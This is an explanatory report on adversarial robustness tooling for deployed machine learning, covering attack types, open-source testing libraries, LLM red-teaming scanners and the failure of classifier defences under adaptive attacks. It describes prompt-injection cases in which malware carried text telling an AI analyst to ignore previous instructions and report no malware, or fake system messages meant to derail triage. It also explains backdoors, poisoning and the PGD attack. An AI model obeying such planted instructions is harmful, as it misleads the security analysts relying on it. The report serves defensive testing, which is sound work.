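# Adversarial robustness tools for deployed machine learning: what they cover, how well they hold and how they fit into cybersecurity

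## What the tools are and what they are meant to stop

Adversarial robustness tools are software and techniques for testing machine learning models against deliberate attack and for defending them. A training algorithm adjusts a model's numerical parameters until its outputs fit the examples in its training data, so no programmer writes the rules the model follows. The study of attacks on such models is called adversarial machine learning, and much of its early work concerned security products. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that researchers showed how to fool spam filters in 2004 and how to corrupt the training data of worm detectors in 2006. The field now also covers the large language models behind chatbots.

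### How each attack would reach a malware filter

An antivirus company might sell businesses a malware filter that contains a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The classifier turns each incoming file into a list of measurements, such as its size and the system functions it calls, and returns a score for how likely the file is to be malicious. The company gathers files from customers and public sharing services, labels them and retrains the classifier regularly. The product also contains a language model that analyzes the code of suspicious files and writes a report for a human analyst.

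The most familiar threat to this product is an **evasion attack**, in which someone changes an input at the time of use so that the trained model gets it wrong. Here a criminal alters a piece of malware, without breaking it, until the classifier scores it as harmless. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, give the usual mathematical form. Let f be the classifier, x the input as a list of numbers and y the correct label. The attacker looks for an altered input A(x) such that

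f(A(x)) ≠ y, while ‖A(x) − x‖ₚ ≤ ε.

The second condition keeps the change small. The number ε is the largest distance allowed, and p determines how to measure it. With p = 2 it is ordinary straight-line distance, and with p = ∞ it is the largest change to any single number. This limit makes sense for photographs, since a person should not notice the change, but it fits malware badly. An attacker can add a lot of padding to a file as long as the file still runs, while changing one byte in the wrong place can break it. Vassilev and colleagues note that methods borrowed from images often change the measurements to values that no working program could have. A malware team may therefore learn little from tests of a defence that use only small numerical changes.

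**Poisoning** happens earlier, when the attacker corrupts the training data so that the trained model misbehaves. An antivirus company is exposed to this because strangers supply many of its files. The attacker may want to ruin the classifier generally, for instance by causing so many false alarms that customers switch it off, or may only want to get one family of malware past it. Vassilev and colleagues cite an incident of the second kind, in which someone submitted similar but not identical samples of a ransomware family so that the VirusTotal scanning service would misclassify it.

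A **backdoor** is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The classifier might learn from poisoned samples that any file containing a particular harmless piece of code is safe, and the attacker would later put that code into real malware. Routine accuracy tests are likely to miss the backdoor because the test files do not contain the trigger. A supplier could also have planted a backdoor in a pre-trained model that the company starts from.

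Anyone who can use the filter can also try to copy it. **Model extraction** means copying a model's abilities or parameters by querying it. For example, a rival might submit many files, record the verdicts and train a new model to give the same ones. The copy may be the goal, or it may be a means of testing evasion attempts in private.

Attackers can also target the **privacy of training data**. In the simplest such attack, membership inference, the attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training set. If the company trained on its customers' documents, that could reveal that a certain customer once held a certain file. Other attacks reconstruct parts of the training data or infer general facts about it, such as the share of records with a sensitive attribute.

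The language model brings two further problems. A **jailbreak** is an input that a user writes to get a language model to break its developer's rules. A customer might get the report-writing model to produce new malware by presenting the request as role-play. **Prompt injection** diverts a language model from its user's task through instructions placed in content the model reads. In this case the attacker is whoever wrote the file, and the analyst does nothing wrong.

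Malware authors have tried to manipulate the AI systems that analyze their code. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a sample containing text that instructed any AI system examining it to ignore its previous instructions and report that it had found no malware. This failed on the two models the researchers tried. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* describes a later implant with 38 fabricated "system" messages, intended to make an AI-assisted triage system abandon or refuse its analysis.

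Vassilev and colleagues call prompt injection "direct" when the user is the attacker and "indirect" when the attack comes through third-party content. From here on, this report uses "prompt injection" only for the indirect kind.

### What the attacker knows, and what counts as success

A **threat model** describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Claims of robustness mean little without one. For example, "the filter resists evasion" could mean that it resists an amateur with one file or a state agency with a stolen copy of the filter.

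Attackers' knowledge of a model is classed mainly as white-box or black-box. A **white-box** attacker can see the model's parameters, and can therefore calculate how a slight change in each input number would change the score, then use those slopes to move the input towards a wrong answer. A **black-box** attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs. The difficulty of a black-box attack depends partly on what the model returns. If the filter displays its score, the attacker can estimate the slopes from changes in the score. If it displays only "malicious" or "clean", the attacker has to trace the boundary between the two by trying different inputs. Grey-box attackers have partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its parameters.

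Vassilev and colleagues defend white-box access as a way to test against the worst case, although it can seem an unfair assumption for a commercial product. A practical reason to assume it is that keeping the parameters secret also protects less than one might expect. In a **transfer attack**, the attacker builds the attack against a substitute model they have full access to, then uses it on the real target. This can work because models trained for the same task often make similar mistakes. An extracted copy of the filter would serve as a substitute, and a freely downloadable model may be enough for attacks on closed language models.

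An attacker's knowledge of the defence matters as much as their knowledge of the model. An **adaptive attack** is designed to defeat a particular defence that the attacker knows about. A **static test set** is a list of known attacks that stays the same whatever the defence. Suppose the antivirus company blocks every file containing the phrase "ignore previous instructions". The block would score perfectly on a static test set of old injections that all use the phrase, but an attacker who knows about it can get past it by using different wording.

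Testers usually report an **attack success rate**, the share of attack attempts judged to have succeeded. For classifiers, they may instead report **robust accuracy**, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a specified attack. The two need not add up to 100 per cent. If the filter catches 95 out of 100 malicious files, but only 60 after an attacker has altered them all, its robust accuracy on those files is 60 per cent. The attack success rate is 37 per cent (35 out of 95) if testers count only the files the filter caught before they were altered, or 40 per cent if they count every miss.

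The number of tries matters more. If an attack works 2 per cent of the time and attempts are independent, someone who makes 100 of them will get through at least once with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. Neither measure includes the drawbacks of the defence. A filter that rejected every file would never miss malware, but it would be unusable because it would also reject every harmless file.

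### Six families of tools

**Attack libraries** are collections of code that generate attacks against a model the tester supplies. IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, for instance, covers evasion, poisoning, extraction and attacks on the privacy of training data. The antivirus company can use one to find out how its classifier fails. Some libraries also include defences.

**Training-time defences** change the model. The best known is adversarial training, which attacks the current version of the model at each step and trains it on the resulting inputs with their correct labels. Other methods remove suspicious samples from the training data, or train a language model to give its developer's instructions priority over text in a document. Differential privacy adds noise during training to limit the influence of each record. It gives a proven bound on what an attacker can learn about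 any one record, but no guarantee against model extraction.

A **guardrail** is a separate filter that checks what goes into or comes out of a language model, without changing the model itself. Many guardrails are themselves language models or classifiers, so an attacker can try to evade them too.

**Language model scanners**, such as Garak and PyRIT, send many attack prompts to a language model and score the replies automatically. The part that decides whether an attack succeeded is the **evaluator**. (The word "scanner" on its own will always mean a tool of this family.)

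**Model-file scanners** work more like ordinary antivirus software. They check a model file for malicious code or signs of tampering before anyone loads it. A backdoor that the model has learned is much harder for them to find, because it consists of parameter values that look like any others.

**Verifiers** produce proofs that no attack within a stated limit can change a model's result. A defence with such a proof is called a **certified defence**. Some verifiers analyse the network's arithmetic directly. Another method, randomised smoothing, has the model classify many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. That answer provably cannot change if the alteration to the input is small enough.

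The table shows the main uses of each family. A dash means the family has no established role against that attack, although researchers have probably tried it.

| Family | Evasion | Poisoning | Backdoors | Model extraction | Training-data privacy | Jailbreaks | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack libraries | test | test | test | test | test | – | – |
| Training-time defences | reduce | reduce | reduce | – | reduce | reduce | reduce |
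| Guardrails | – | – | – | – | block some leaks | block | block |
| Language model scanners | – | – | – | – | test for leaks | test | test |
| Model-file scanners | – | – | detect tampered files | – | – | – | – |
| Verifiers | prove limits | prove limits | prove limits | – | – | – | only for the system around the model |

The tools offer the fewest defences against model extraction. Libraries can run the attack, but the usual defences are ordinary controls, such as capping the number of queries and watching for unusual ones. Vassilev and colleagues warn that a determined attacker with enough resources can get round these controls.

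### Why a model weakness is not an ordinary software flaw

When somebody finds a security flaw in software, the vendor normally corrects the code and customers install the patch. In SQL injection, a standard example, an attacker types database commands into a web form and a badly written site runs them. The fix is to pass the form's contents to the database separately from the command, so that the database cannot treat them as commands.

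*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that comparing the two is dangerous despite their apparent similarity. A language model receives the developer's instructions and an untrusted file as a single run of text, and predicts what comes next. It has no built-in separation between instructions and data that a patch could restore. Training and careful formatting can make an injection less likely to work, but if this argument is right, they may never rule it out.

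The classifier's weaknesses also don't come from a faulty line of code. Perhaps most of the harmless files in the training data contained text from well-known commercial programs, and the classifier learned to treat such text as a sign of safety. The pattern was real in that data, and using it probably improved accuracy, but an attacker can paste the same text into malware. The company can retrain on the altered files, which shifts the boundary between "malicious" and "clean" around those examples, but the new boundary will have its own weaknesses, and the model may get worse at classifying ordinary files. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in its summary of *Securing AI* that patches for machine learning "often only partially close the security hole".

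Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, point out that retraining a model to fix a weakness may be expensive or infeasible. They add that a weakness may exist in one customer's version of a model but not in another's, or disappear at the next update, which can inconvenience attackers too. It is also unclear what should count as a vulnerability, since someone who wears sunglasses in front of a face recognition camera may be trying to fool it or may only be shielding their eyes from the sun. Musser and colleagues expect organisations to concentrate on limiting the damage, and sometimes to keep systems running with known weaknesses.

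Ordinary security work still applies to models. Musser and colleagues think existing risk management frameworks can accommodate these weaknesses with some adjustment. Raff and colleagues go further and separate the security of a system from the robustness of its model. They argue that a company can often manage the risk by changing the system, without paying for a robust model. David C similarly advises using conventional means to restrict what a language model's output can trigger. For example, if the report-writing model in the malware filter cannot release a quarantined file, an injected instruction to release it will fail.

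### What different kinds of evidence can show

A tool's code repository is good evidence of what the tool contains, which kinds of model it supports and whether anyone still maintains it. Finding out whether its defences work requires experiments. An attack that succeeds proves that a defence can fail under the stated threat model, but if the attack fails, a better one may still succeed. Measured robust accuracy is therefore best read as an upper limit on the model's accuracy against the strongest attack that the threat model allows. How close it is to the true figure depends on how hard the testers tried to break the defence, and in particular on whether they used adaptive attacks.

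A proof removes that uncertainty for every attack within its stated limit but guarantees nothing beyond it, so its usefulness to the antivirus company depends on whether real malware authors stay within that limit.

Tests on commercial products cover the whole system, including guardrails and query limits that laboratory studies tend to leave out. However, the testers usually cannot see which part stopped an attack, and the vendor may change the product soon afterwards. Incident reports can show that someone outside a laboratory considered an attack worth attempting, but they are poor evidence of how common attacks are, because a successful evasion triggers no alert and victims have reasons not to disclose attacks.

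Surveys of practitioners record what people say they use and worry about, which helps in judging adoption, but a respondent who has seen no attacks may be unable to detect them. Standards show what an agency or committee thinks organisations should do. They can require a company to test its malware filter against evasion even when no available test is very good.

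## What the open-source toolkits contain and who maintains them

A testing library needs regular work to stay usable, because researchers keep publishing new attacks and the library depends on frameworks for building and training models, such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, that change. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of 28 tools on the code-hosting site GitHub to assess how much of this work gets done.

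They began with 11 established tools from an earlier review and drew up 43 search terms from those tools' descriptions and code. For each term, they took up to ten of the most-starred Python projects (a star on GitHub is roughly a public bookmark) and up to ten results from a code search. This produced 334 new candidates. They kept only reusable software for testing robustness that had adequate documentation and an open-source licence. That ruled out course exercises, loose scripts and code that only reproduced one paper, and left 17 of the new candidates.

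### Five active tools out of 28

Owotogbe and colleagues counted a tool as active on 21 January 2026 if its main line of code had received at least one commit, or recorded change, in the previous 180 days. Five tools were active: the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, SecML-Malware, SecML-Torch, ASTRA-RL and LLMart. Another 22 were inactive. The remaining tool, PromptBench, was read-only because its owner had archived it.

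Owotogbe and colleagues also estimated how long development usually lasts. A plain average of lifespans would mislead because nobody knows when the five active tools will stop. They therefore used a Kaplan–Meier estimate, a standard method in medical research, which counts each of those tools as still active up to the present and assumes nothing about its future. Leaving out the archived tool, the median time from first commit to inactivity was 40.63 months. The estimated chance of still being active was 92 per cent after one year and 30 per cent after five. The paper also contains a lower set of figures, with a median of 34.7 months. The difference between the medians is almost exactly 180 days, so the lower one probably measures development up to the last commit instead of 180 days after it.

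A toolkit labelled "inactive" can still be usable, because a published attack is a fixed procedure and correct code for it needs changing only when the software around it changes. AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that researchers use as a standard test of image classifiers, had its last commit in 2023, and leaving it unchanged helps keep results comparable from year to year. Developers may also be working in branches or private copies not covered by the 180-day rule.

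Still, most of the inactive tools had stopped well before the cut-off, with 12 of the 22 receiving their last commit in 2023 or earlier. A team that adopts one of these should first test it with current versions of its own software and expect to fix any incompatibilities itself.

The study also found that 89.1 per cent of the attacks the tools support are evasion attacks, which leaves about a tenth for poisoning, backdoors, model extraction and everything else. One likely reason is that testing evasion requires only a finished model, while testing poisoning requires retraining the model on corrupted data. Only three of the 28 tools target large language models, and 15 contain no defences. The antivirus company from the earlier example would find plenty of code for altering inputs to its classifier, but much less for checking whether strangers' submissions could corrupt its training data.

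### Inside the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is the broadest of the 28 toolkits. Owotogbe and colleagues count 74 attacks and 37 defences in it, nearly a third of all the defences in their table.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documentation lists more than 50 evasion attacks, although some entries are the same attack written for different frameworks. The attacks include patches that fool object detectors, altered audio that fools speech recognition, and one attack on malware classifiers. The other kinds of attack are in separate modules.

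The defences work at different points:

- Preprocessors alter an input before the model receives it, for example by compressing an image.
- Trainers carry out adversarial training in several versions.
- Detectors flag suspicious inputs or training samples.
- Postprocessors change what the model returns, for instance by rounding its scores so that someone copying it learns less.
- Transformers produce a modified model.

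ART also computes robustness metrics and implements certified methods such as randomised smoothing. Its developers include defences so that people can test and compare them.

A wrapper, called an estimator in ART, connects these parts. A user places the model in the wrapper for its framework and supplies a few details, such as the shape of the inputs and the number of categories. The attack code can then get predictions from the wrapper, or the slopes that a white-box attack needs, so one implementation of an attack can run against models built in different frameworks. ART also has a black-box wrapper, which needs only a function that accepts inputs and returns predictions.

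To test its classifier, the antivirus company would wrap the model in ART, choose an attack and a limit on how much it can change each input, and pass in a set of malicious files, each represented as a list of measurements. ART would return altered lists, and the company would run the classifier on them to calculate its robust accuracy.

Besides using the library, the company still has to write the code that turns files into measurements and check that each altered list of measurements matches a file that would still run. It must decide which attackers matter and how large a change to allow. If it has added its own defence, it needs an adaptive attack on that defence, which no general library can supply ready-made. It also needs a way to repeat the tests after each retraining and send the failures to someone who can act on them. SecML-Malware could reduce some of this work because it is designed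 for Windows malware classifiers and contains 15 attacks, though it has no defences.

IBM released ART in 2018 and moved it in 2020 to the LF AI & Data Foundation, the part of the Linux Foundation that hosts AI projects. ART later reached "graduated" status, which the foundation gives to projects with wide adoption, contributions from several organisations and documented governance. IBM Research says its own team leads the development. The US government has also supported the work. DOT&E's *GARD* (2022), a Defense Department project page, lists ART among the products of a programme sponsored by DARPA, the department's research agency.

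The project's formal governance is stronger than its day-to-day staffing. The Linux Foundation's LFX Insights page lists contributors from 126 organisations, but only three active maintainers who can merge changes into the code, and a median response time of 30 days. It rates the project's health as "fair", partly because development is slow.

In June 2026, Pepy, a site that tracks downloads of Python packages, listed version 1.20.1, from July 2025, as the latest release of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). OpenTrain's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* dated the last change to the repository to 12 December 2025, which was then 180 days ago. Without a new commit, ART would soon fail the activity test it had passed in January.

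Even a maintained library can drop support for frameworks its users rely on. According to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*, this release added support for newer object detectors and removed support for MXNet and TensorFlow 1, although ART's documentation lists both frameworks as supported. A team whose model uses either framework may therefore need an older version of ART. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend recording the tool's exact version or commit, the framework versions and the test settings, so that someone can repeat the evaluation after the project has changed or stopped.

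### CleverHans, Foolbox, TextAttack and Counterfit

The table sets four other well-known libraries beside ART, using the counts from Owotogbe and colleagues. All except ART were inactive in January 2026.

| Library | Origin | Attacks | Defences | First commit | Last commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART | IBM | 74 | 37 | 2017 | 2025 |
| CleverHans | Academic | 18 | 1 | 2016 | 2023 |
| Foolbox | Academic | 55 | 0 | 2017 | 2024 |
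| TextAttack | Academic | 16 | 0 | 2019 | 2025 |
| Counterfit | Microsoft | 82 | 0 | 2021 | 2025 |

CleverHans is the oldest of the 28 tools and the most popular by GitHub stars, with 6,402. It gained 221 of those stars in 2025, two years after its last commit, so star counts are a poor guide to whether a project is still maintained. Foolbox has three times as many attacks as CleverHans and is only for evaluating models. It suits a team that wants to attack a classifier and doesn't need the rest of ART.

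TextAttack is for models that process text, and it supports data preparation and training as well as attacks. Its attacks predate current chatbots, so a team testing for jailbreaks would do better with one of the newer tools below.

Counterfit has the most attacks in the table, 82, but only 64 commits in its repository, because Microsoft built it on top of existing libraries, including ART. Its total therefore includes attacks that those libraries already offer. If one of the libraries changes, Counterfit may need to be updated to match.

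### Tools for testing language models

The study's table includes none of the best-known tools for testing language models. The study took its search terms from the older libraries, but newer projects tend to advertise "red teaming", testing a system by attacking it. The search also covered only Python projects, and Promptfoo's developers distribute it mainly as a JavaScript package.

Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) gives these figures for five of them, read from GitHub on 9 November 2026.

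| Tool | Owner | Latest release | Last commit | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | NVIDIA | 0.17.1, 16 October | 6 November | Apache 2.0 |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | 1.1.0, 4 September | 9 November | MIT |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | 0.125.1, 25 October | 9 November | MIT |
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | 0.3.288, 7 November | 9 November | MIT |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Tencent | 4.6.9, 5 November | 5 November | Apache 2.0 |

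All five would easily pass the 180-day test, as would all but two of the ten open-source tools in the full comparison, FuzzyAI and promptmap. That is a much higher share than the study's five out of 28, but the samples are very different. A buyer's guide favours tools that are in use now, while the study covered libraries going back to 2016. Some of the newer projects are also too young to show much about how long they will last. ecosyste.ms, a database of software packages, dates Promptfoo's first release to May 2023, so by November 2026 it had only just outlasted the study's median.

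**garak** comes closest to a conventional security scanner. Its attack prompts come from a large collection of "probes", and separate "detectors" do the job of an evaluator, although NVIDIA uses "evaluator" for the code that scores the overall results. garak can test a bare model or send its prompts to the web interface of a finished application. Testing the application is more informative for the antivirus company, because its product puts other software around the model. *Red team your AI model with garak* (Aracan, 2026), a tutorial for Red Hat's developer site, presents garak as a first scan that a team can run on an internal chatbot with hardware it already owns.

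NVIDIA has a commercial reason to maintain garak. According to *Garak Assess*, a review by the consultancy Rubinlake, NVIDIA's NeMo Auditor product runs garak's probes and detectors, and NVIDIA has committed to contributing to garak over the long term. The review also advises against using garak's scores alone to decide whether to ship a product.

**PyRIT**, a Python framework, takes more skill to use because a security team has to write its own attack scripts and choose sensible goals for them. The attacks can run over several turns of conversation, so they can imitate a person who tries to jailbreak a chatbot by adjusting each message to its last reply. A fixed list of single prompts cannot do this.

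**Promptfoo** combines attack tests with ordinary quality tests. A developer can use it to check whether a chatbot answers correctly, compare several companies' models on the same questions and scan for security weaknesses. It can also run automatically whenever someone changes the application's code. Promptfoo released 411 versions between May 2023 and May 2026, according to ecosyste.ms, or about one every three days. Much of that effort goes into keeping up with other companies' products. For example, the January 2026 highlights in Promptfoo's *Release Notes* include connections to several new model and video services, alongside new attack tests for telecoms companies.

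**Inspect** is a general framework for evaluating language models and agents (models that can act through other software). Security testing is only one possible use. A team would choose Inspect to design its own tests, for example to measure both how well an agent does useful work and how well it resists attack.

**AI-Infra-Guard** attacks agents, looks for known vulnerabilities in AI infrastructure, and scans the servers that connect agents to outside tools and data. The project warns users not to expose its web platform, which has no authentication, to the public internet.

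### What acquisitions do to independence

In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy Promptfoo and build its technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for companies that want to run AI agents. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, founders Webster and D'Angelo promised that the tool would stay open source and keep supporting models from many providers. They said Promptfoo had 23 staff and more than 350,000 developers as users, with 130,000 active each month. The project page now describes the tool as part of OpenAI. The tool still has an MIT licence, which allows anyone to copy the code and develop it separately.

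OpenAI's ownership of Promptfoo is a worry because customers use the tool to look for faults in OpenAI's models. *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition*, a note from the investment research firm Sacra, argues that businesses using several companies' models may come to see Promptfoo as biased towards OpenAI, even if it works equally well with all of them. This is a prediction about buyers, and the note gives no evidence that the tests have become less strict on OpenAI's models.

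The owner could bias the toolkit without meaning to, because it decides which attacks its staff write first and which models they try them on. It could also delay a test that made one of its own products look bad. Outsiders can inspect the public code and add tests, but they cannot see what the staff decided not to build. The licence allows others to develop their own version, but they would have to match a paid team that releases a new one every few days.

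Few of these tools were independent of model developers even before this deal. NVIDIA, Microsoft and Tencent also develop AI models, so Inspect is now the only one of the five tools whose owner does not. Moving to a commercial alternative may not help much. Sacra suggests SPLX as a neutral choice, but the security company Zscaler had announced its purchase of SPLX in November 2025. Agent Security Index also records Anaconda's purchase of Enkrypt AI, announced in August 2026, and an agreement by CrowdStrike to buy Dreadnode, which had not closed by 9 November. A security company has less reason to favour one model maker, but it may profit when a test finds problems that it sells other products to fix.

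A customer can reduce its dependence on any one owner by running a second tool from a different organisation and keeping the full record of prompts and replies. If the two tools give different results, the customer's staff can read the replies and judge which is correct.

### What repository data cannot show

GitHub's records cover only public activity, so they miss private use, such as a bank running its own copy of ART every week. A star may come from a regular user or from someone who never installed the software. Download counts provide only some of the missing information because they include downloads by automated systems, which may fetch the same package repeatedly. Pepy recorded 27,716 downloads of ART in the 30 days before its June 2026 reading, and 1.9 million in total.

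A busy repository also doesn't prove that the code is correct. A mistake in an attack could make it too weak, and the model under test would then look more robust than it is. Users may never notice, because they were hoping the attack would fail.

A testing tool can also be a security risk. NIST's *CVE-2026-31229 Detail* (2026) describes a flaw in the part of ART that works with Kubeflow, a system for running machine learning jobs. A malicious model file could run an attacker's code on the machine running the robustness test. Debian's *CVE-2026-31228* describes a second way to run code through the same component. Both flaws affect versions up to 1.20.1, the latest release when Pepy took its reading. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-31229 adversarial-robustness-toolbox* (2026) rates the first flaw as high severity, and in July it listed no fixed version. Teams that never use the Kubeflow component avoid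 both flaws, but an isolated machine would be sensible for anyone testing model files from strangers.

The effect on security is even harder to see from outside. A repository may show that garak gained a new probe in October, but not whether the probe found a weakness in anyone's chatbot, whether the owner fixed it, or whether an attacker would have exploited it.

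## Laboratory tests of defences for classifiers

Researchers test a defence by attacking it. Most published tests use image classifiers, for which it makes most sense to limit the attacker to small changes. In these tests, researchers have repeatedly concluded that a defence was strong when it had only withstood a weak attack.

### How tiny changes add up

A linear model shows why small changes can matter so much. Suppose an image consists of 1,000 numbers, and the classifier multiplies each one by a weight and adds the results:

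score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀

A positive score means "cat" and a negative score means "dog". Every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, and the attacker may change each of the 1,000 input numbers by at most 0.01. To get a dog classified as a cat, the attacker adds 0.01 wherever the weight is positive and subtracts 0.01 wherever it is negative. Each change raises the score by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, so all 1,000 changes together raise it by 1.0. A dog that scored −0.6 now scores 0.4 and is classified as a cat.

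Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by about 0.03 (0.001 times the square root of 1,000). A classifier can therefore cope well with noisy images and still fail against an attacker who knows its weights. The problem also grows with the length of the input if the weights stay the same size. Each photograph in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories, contains 3,072 numbers. Classifiers for ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 categories, commonly take about 150,000.

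Neural networks are nonlinear, but they often behave roughly like linear models close to any one image. A white-box attacker can calculate the network's slopes there and use them as the linear model's weights.

### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

The standard attack of this kind is **projected gradient descent** (PGD). "Gradient" is the mathematical name for the full list of slopes, one for each number in the input. The attack works as follows:

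1. Start from the original image x, or from a random point within the permitted distance ε of it.
2. Calculate the loss, a number that is higher the more wrong the classifier's answer is, and the slope of the loss for each number in the image.
3. Move every number by a small step α in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Pull back any number that is now more than ε from its original value or outside the valid range for a colour. This is the "projection".
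5. Repeat from step 2.

Against the linear model, one large step would be enough, because its slopes are the same everywhere. A neural network's slopes change as the image changes, so the attacker has to keep recalculating them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) used 100 to 10,000 rounds of this, depending on how long the attack took to stop improving.

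Adversarial training turns this attack into a defence. Let θ stand for the classifier's parameters, δ for the attacker's change and ℓ for the loss. Training then looks for

min over θ of the average, over all training examples (x, y), of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the permitted change that increases the loss most, and in the outer problem, the developer chooses parameters that keep the loss low despite that change. PGD only approximates a solution to the inner problem and may miss the worst change, so the trained model has no guarantee of robustness.

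Adversarial training with seven-step PGD needs eight gradient calculations per update, compared with one in ordinary training. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites a range of 3 to 30 times the training time of an ordinary model. Wang, Li and colleagues reduced the computation by training mostly on shrunken images with a one-step attack, then briefly on full-size images with a three-step attack. In one comparison, using smaller images in the first stage saved three-quarters of the computation, but accuracy fell from 75.5 to 73.0 per cent on unaltered images and from 54.5 to 52.5 per cent under a 20-step PGD attack.

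Adversarial training also tends to lower a classifier's clean accuracy, meaning its accuracy on unaltered inputs. Researchers usually report clean accuracy but not what an ordinary model of the same design would have scored. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) provides this comparison for 186 robust models. On ImageNet, the clean accuracy of 30 robust models was on average 8.5 percentage points lower than that of ordinary models with the same architecture. In the most heavily studied test, on CIFAR-10, the gap was 7.9 points for the 41 models with an exact match. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories, it was 14.0 points for ten models.

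Some of these gaps may reflect other differences in training, because Bunzel took the ordinary models' scores from earlier papers and public collections. One ImageNet model scored 0.39 points above its ordinary counterpart. Still, a loss of 8.5 points would mean 85 more mistakes in every 1,000 ordinary images, and a company would have those extra mistakes every day, whether or not anyone attacked it.

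### Defences that failed against adaptive attacks

Many researchers have looked for defences that need less computation. Athalye and colleagues examined nine that had been accepted for the 2018 ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were presented as robust against white-box attackers, and the study left out defences that came with proofs. Seven of the nine relied on **obfuscated gradients**. Such a defence disrupts the gradients, or slopes, that PGD follows, but altered images within the permitted distance can still fool the classifier.

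For example, a defence might round off every colour value before classifying the image. A tiny change then usually has no effect on the score, so the slopes are zero and PGD has no direction to move in. Athalye and colleagues used a smooth approximation of such steps to calculate the slopes, but kept the real step when calculating the classifier's answer. Some other defences altered each image at random, which changed the slopes on every run, so the researchers averaged them over many runs. Where a defence's long chain of computation made the slopes almost zero or enormous, they rewrote the problem using different variables.

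These attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partially, within the limits the original papers set. Accuracy fell to 0 per cent for four of them, and to 5, 9 and 55 per cent for the others. These figures are for each paper's technique alone, though some papers had combined theirs with adversarial training. The two papers that did not rely on obfuscated gradients both used forms of adversarial training. The version by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, which trains on PGD attacks, kept 47 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The other kept 15 per cent, against attacks that could change the images about half as much.

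Athalye and colleagues also listed checks for whether an attack is getting stuck. An attack with many steps should do at least as well as one with a single step, and a white-box attacker should do at least as well as a black-box one. If there is no limit on how much the picture can be changed, every attack should succeed, since the attacker could replace the picture altogether. Anyone reading a paper on a new defence can apply these checks to its results without running any code.

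Defences kept failing after the rules were published. In 2020 Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini and two colleagues studied 13 defences published since 2018. They found that all 13 could be broken, even though some of the original papers had already tried adaptive attacks, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts. A weak adaptive attack can evidently mislead researchers just as a standard attack can, and the people who built a defence may not be the best people to break it.

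### The Sabre dispute

Sabre, a defence that Alec Diallo and Paul Patras presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024, filters noise out of an input before the classifier receives it. They reported that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29 to 11 per cent.

Carlini (2024) broke the released code in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*. Its developers changed it three times in response, and he broke each new version. The table gives his account of the four rounds. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits.

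| Version | What hid the weakness | Result once Carlini corrected for it |
|---|---|---|
| First | The test code replaced Sabre's usable slopes with a poor estimate | 0% accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 |
| Second | A new rounding step had slopes that pointed away from successful attacks | 100% attack success on CIFAR-10, 21% on MNIST |
| Third | A different rounding step made the slopes zero | 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
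| Fourth | PGD moved in the wrong direction and raised accuracy to 100% | 4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 |

Each correction took one small edit, and Carlini broke the third version on the day its developers finished releasing it. His second result on CIFAR-10 is weaker evidence than the third because he had to train that model himself, whereas Sabre's developers supplied the model for the third. The rounding step probably explains Sabre's apparent partial success on MNIST in the second round. It turned every pixel black or white, which undoes most small changes to a handwritten digit. Earlier researchers who used this kind of rounding alone reported an attack success rate of only 13 per cent.

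The original paper also contained some of the warning signs. On a set of spoken commands, Sabre's accuracy was 83.57 per cent without an attack and 95.68 per cent under a 20-step PGD attack. In another test, it scored about 92.66 per cent even though the attacker could change every pixel by half the full brightness range. Changes of that size can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier can label better than by guessing.

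Carlini sent Diallo and Patras an advance copy of his criticisms of their tests, and they replied. They argued that Sabre filters more strongly when it finds more noise, so higher accuracy under attack was to be expected. They accepted the reasoning about grey squares in theory, but said it did not guarantee that any attack method would find such changes. They had used "adaptive attacks" to mean choosing the most effective of several existing attacks for each input. They considered attacks designed specifically against Sabre and attacks that do not use gradients to be outside the paper's scope.

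Their point about filtering could explain a modest rise in accuracy under attack. The answer about grey squares is much less convincing. If successful attacks must exist and the tests did not find them, the 92.66 per cent figure reflects the weakness of the tests and is no evidence that Sabre would resist a better attacker. Carlini objected that the paper had never stated its unusual definition of an adaptive attack. He added that anyone who can calculate gradients can also ignore them, so a white-box threat model has to include attacks that don't use gradients.

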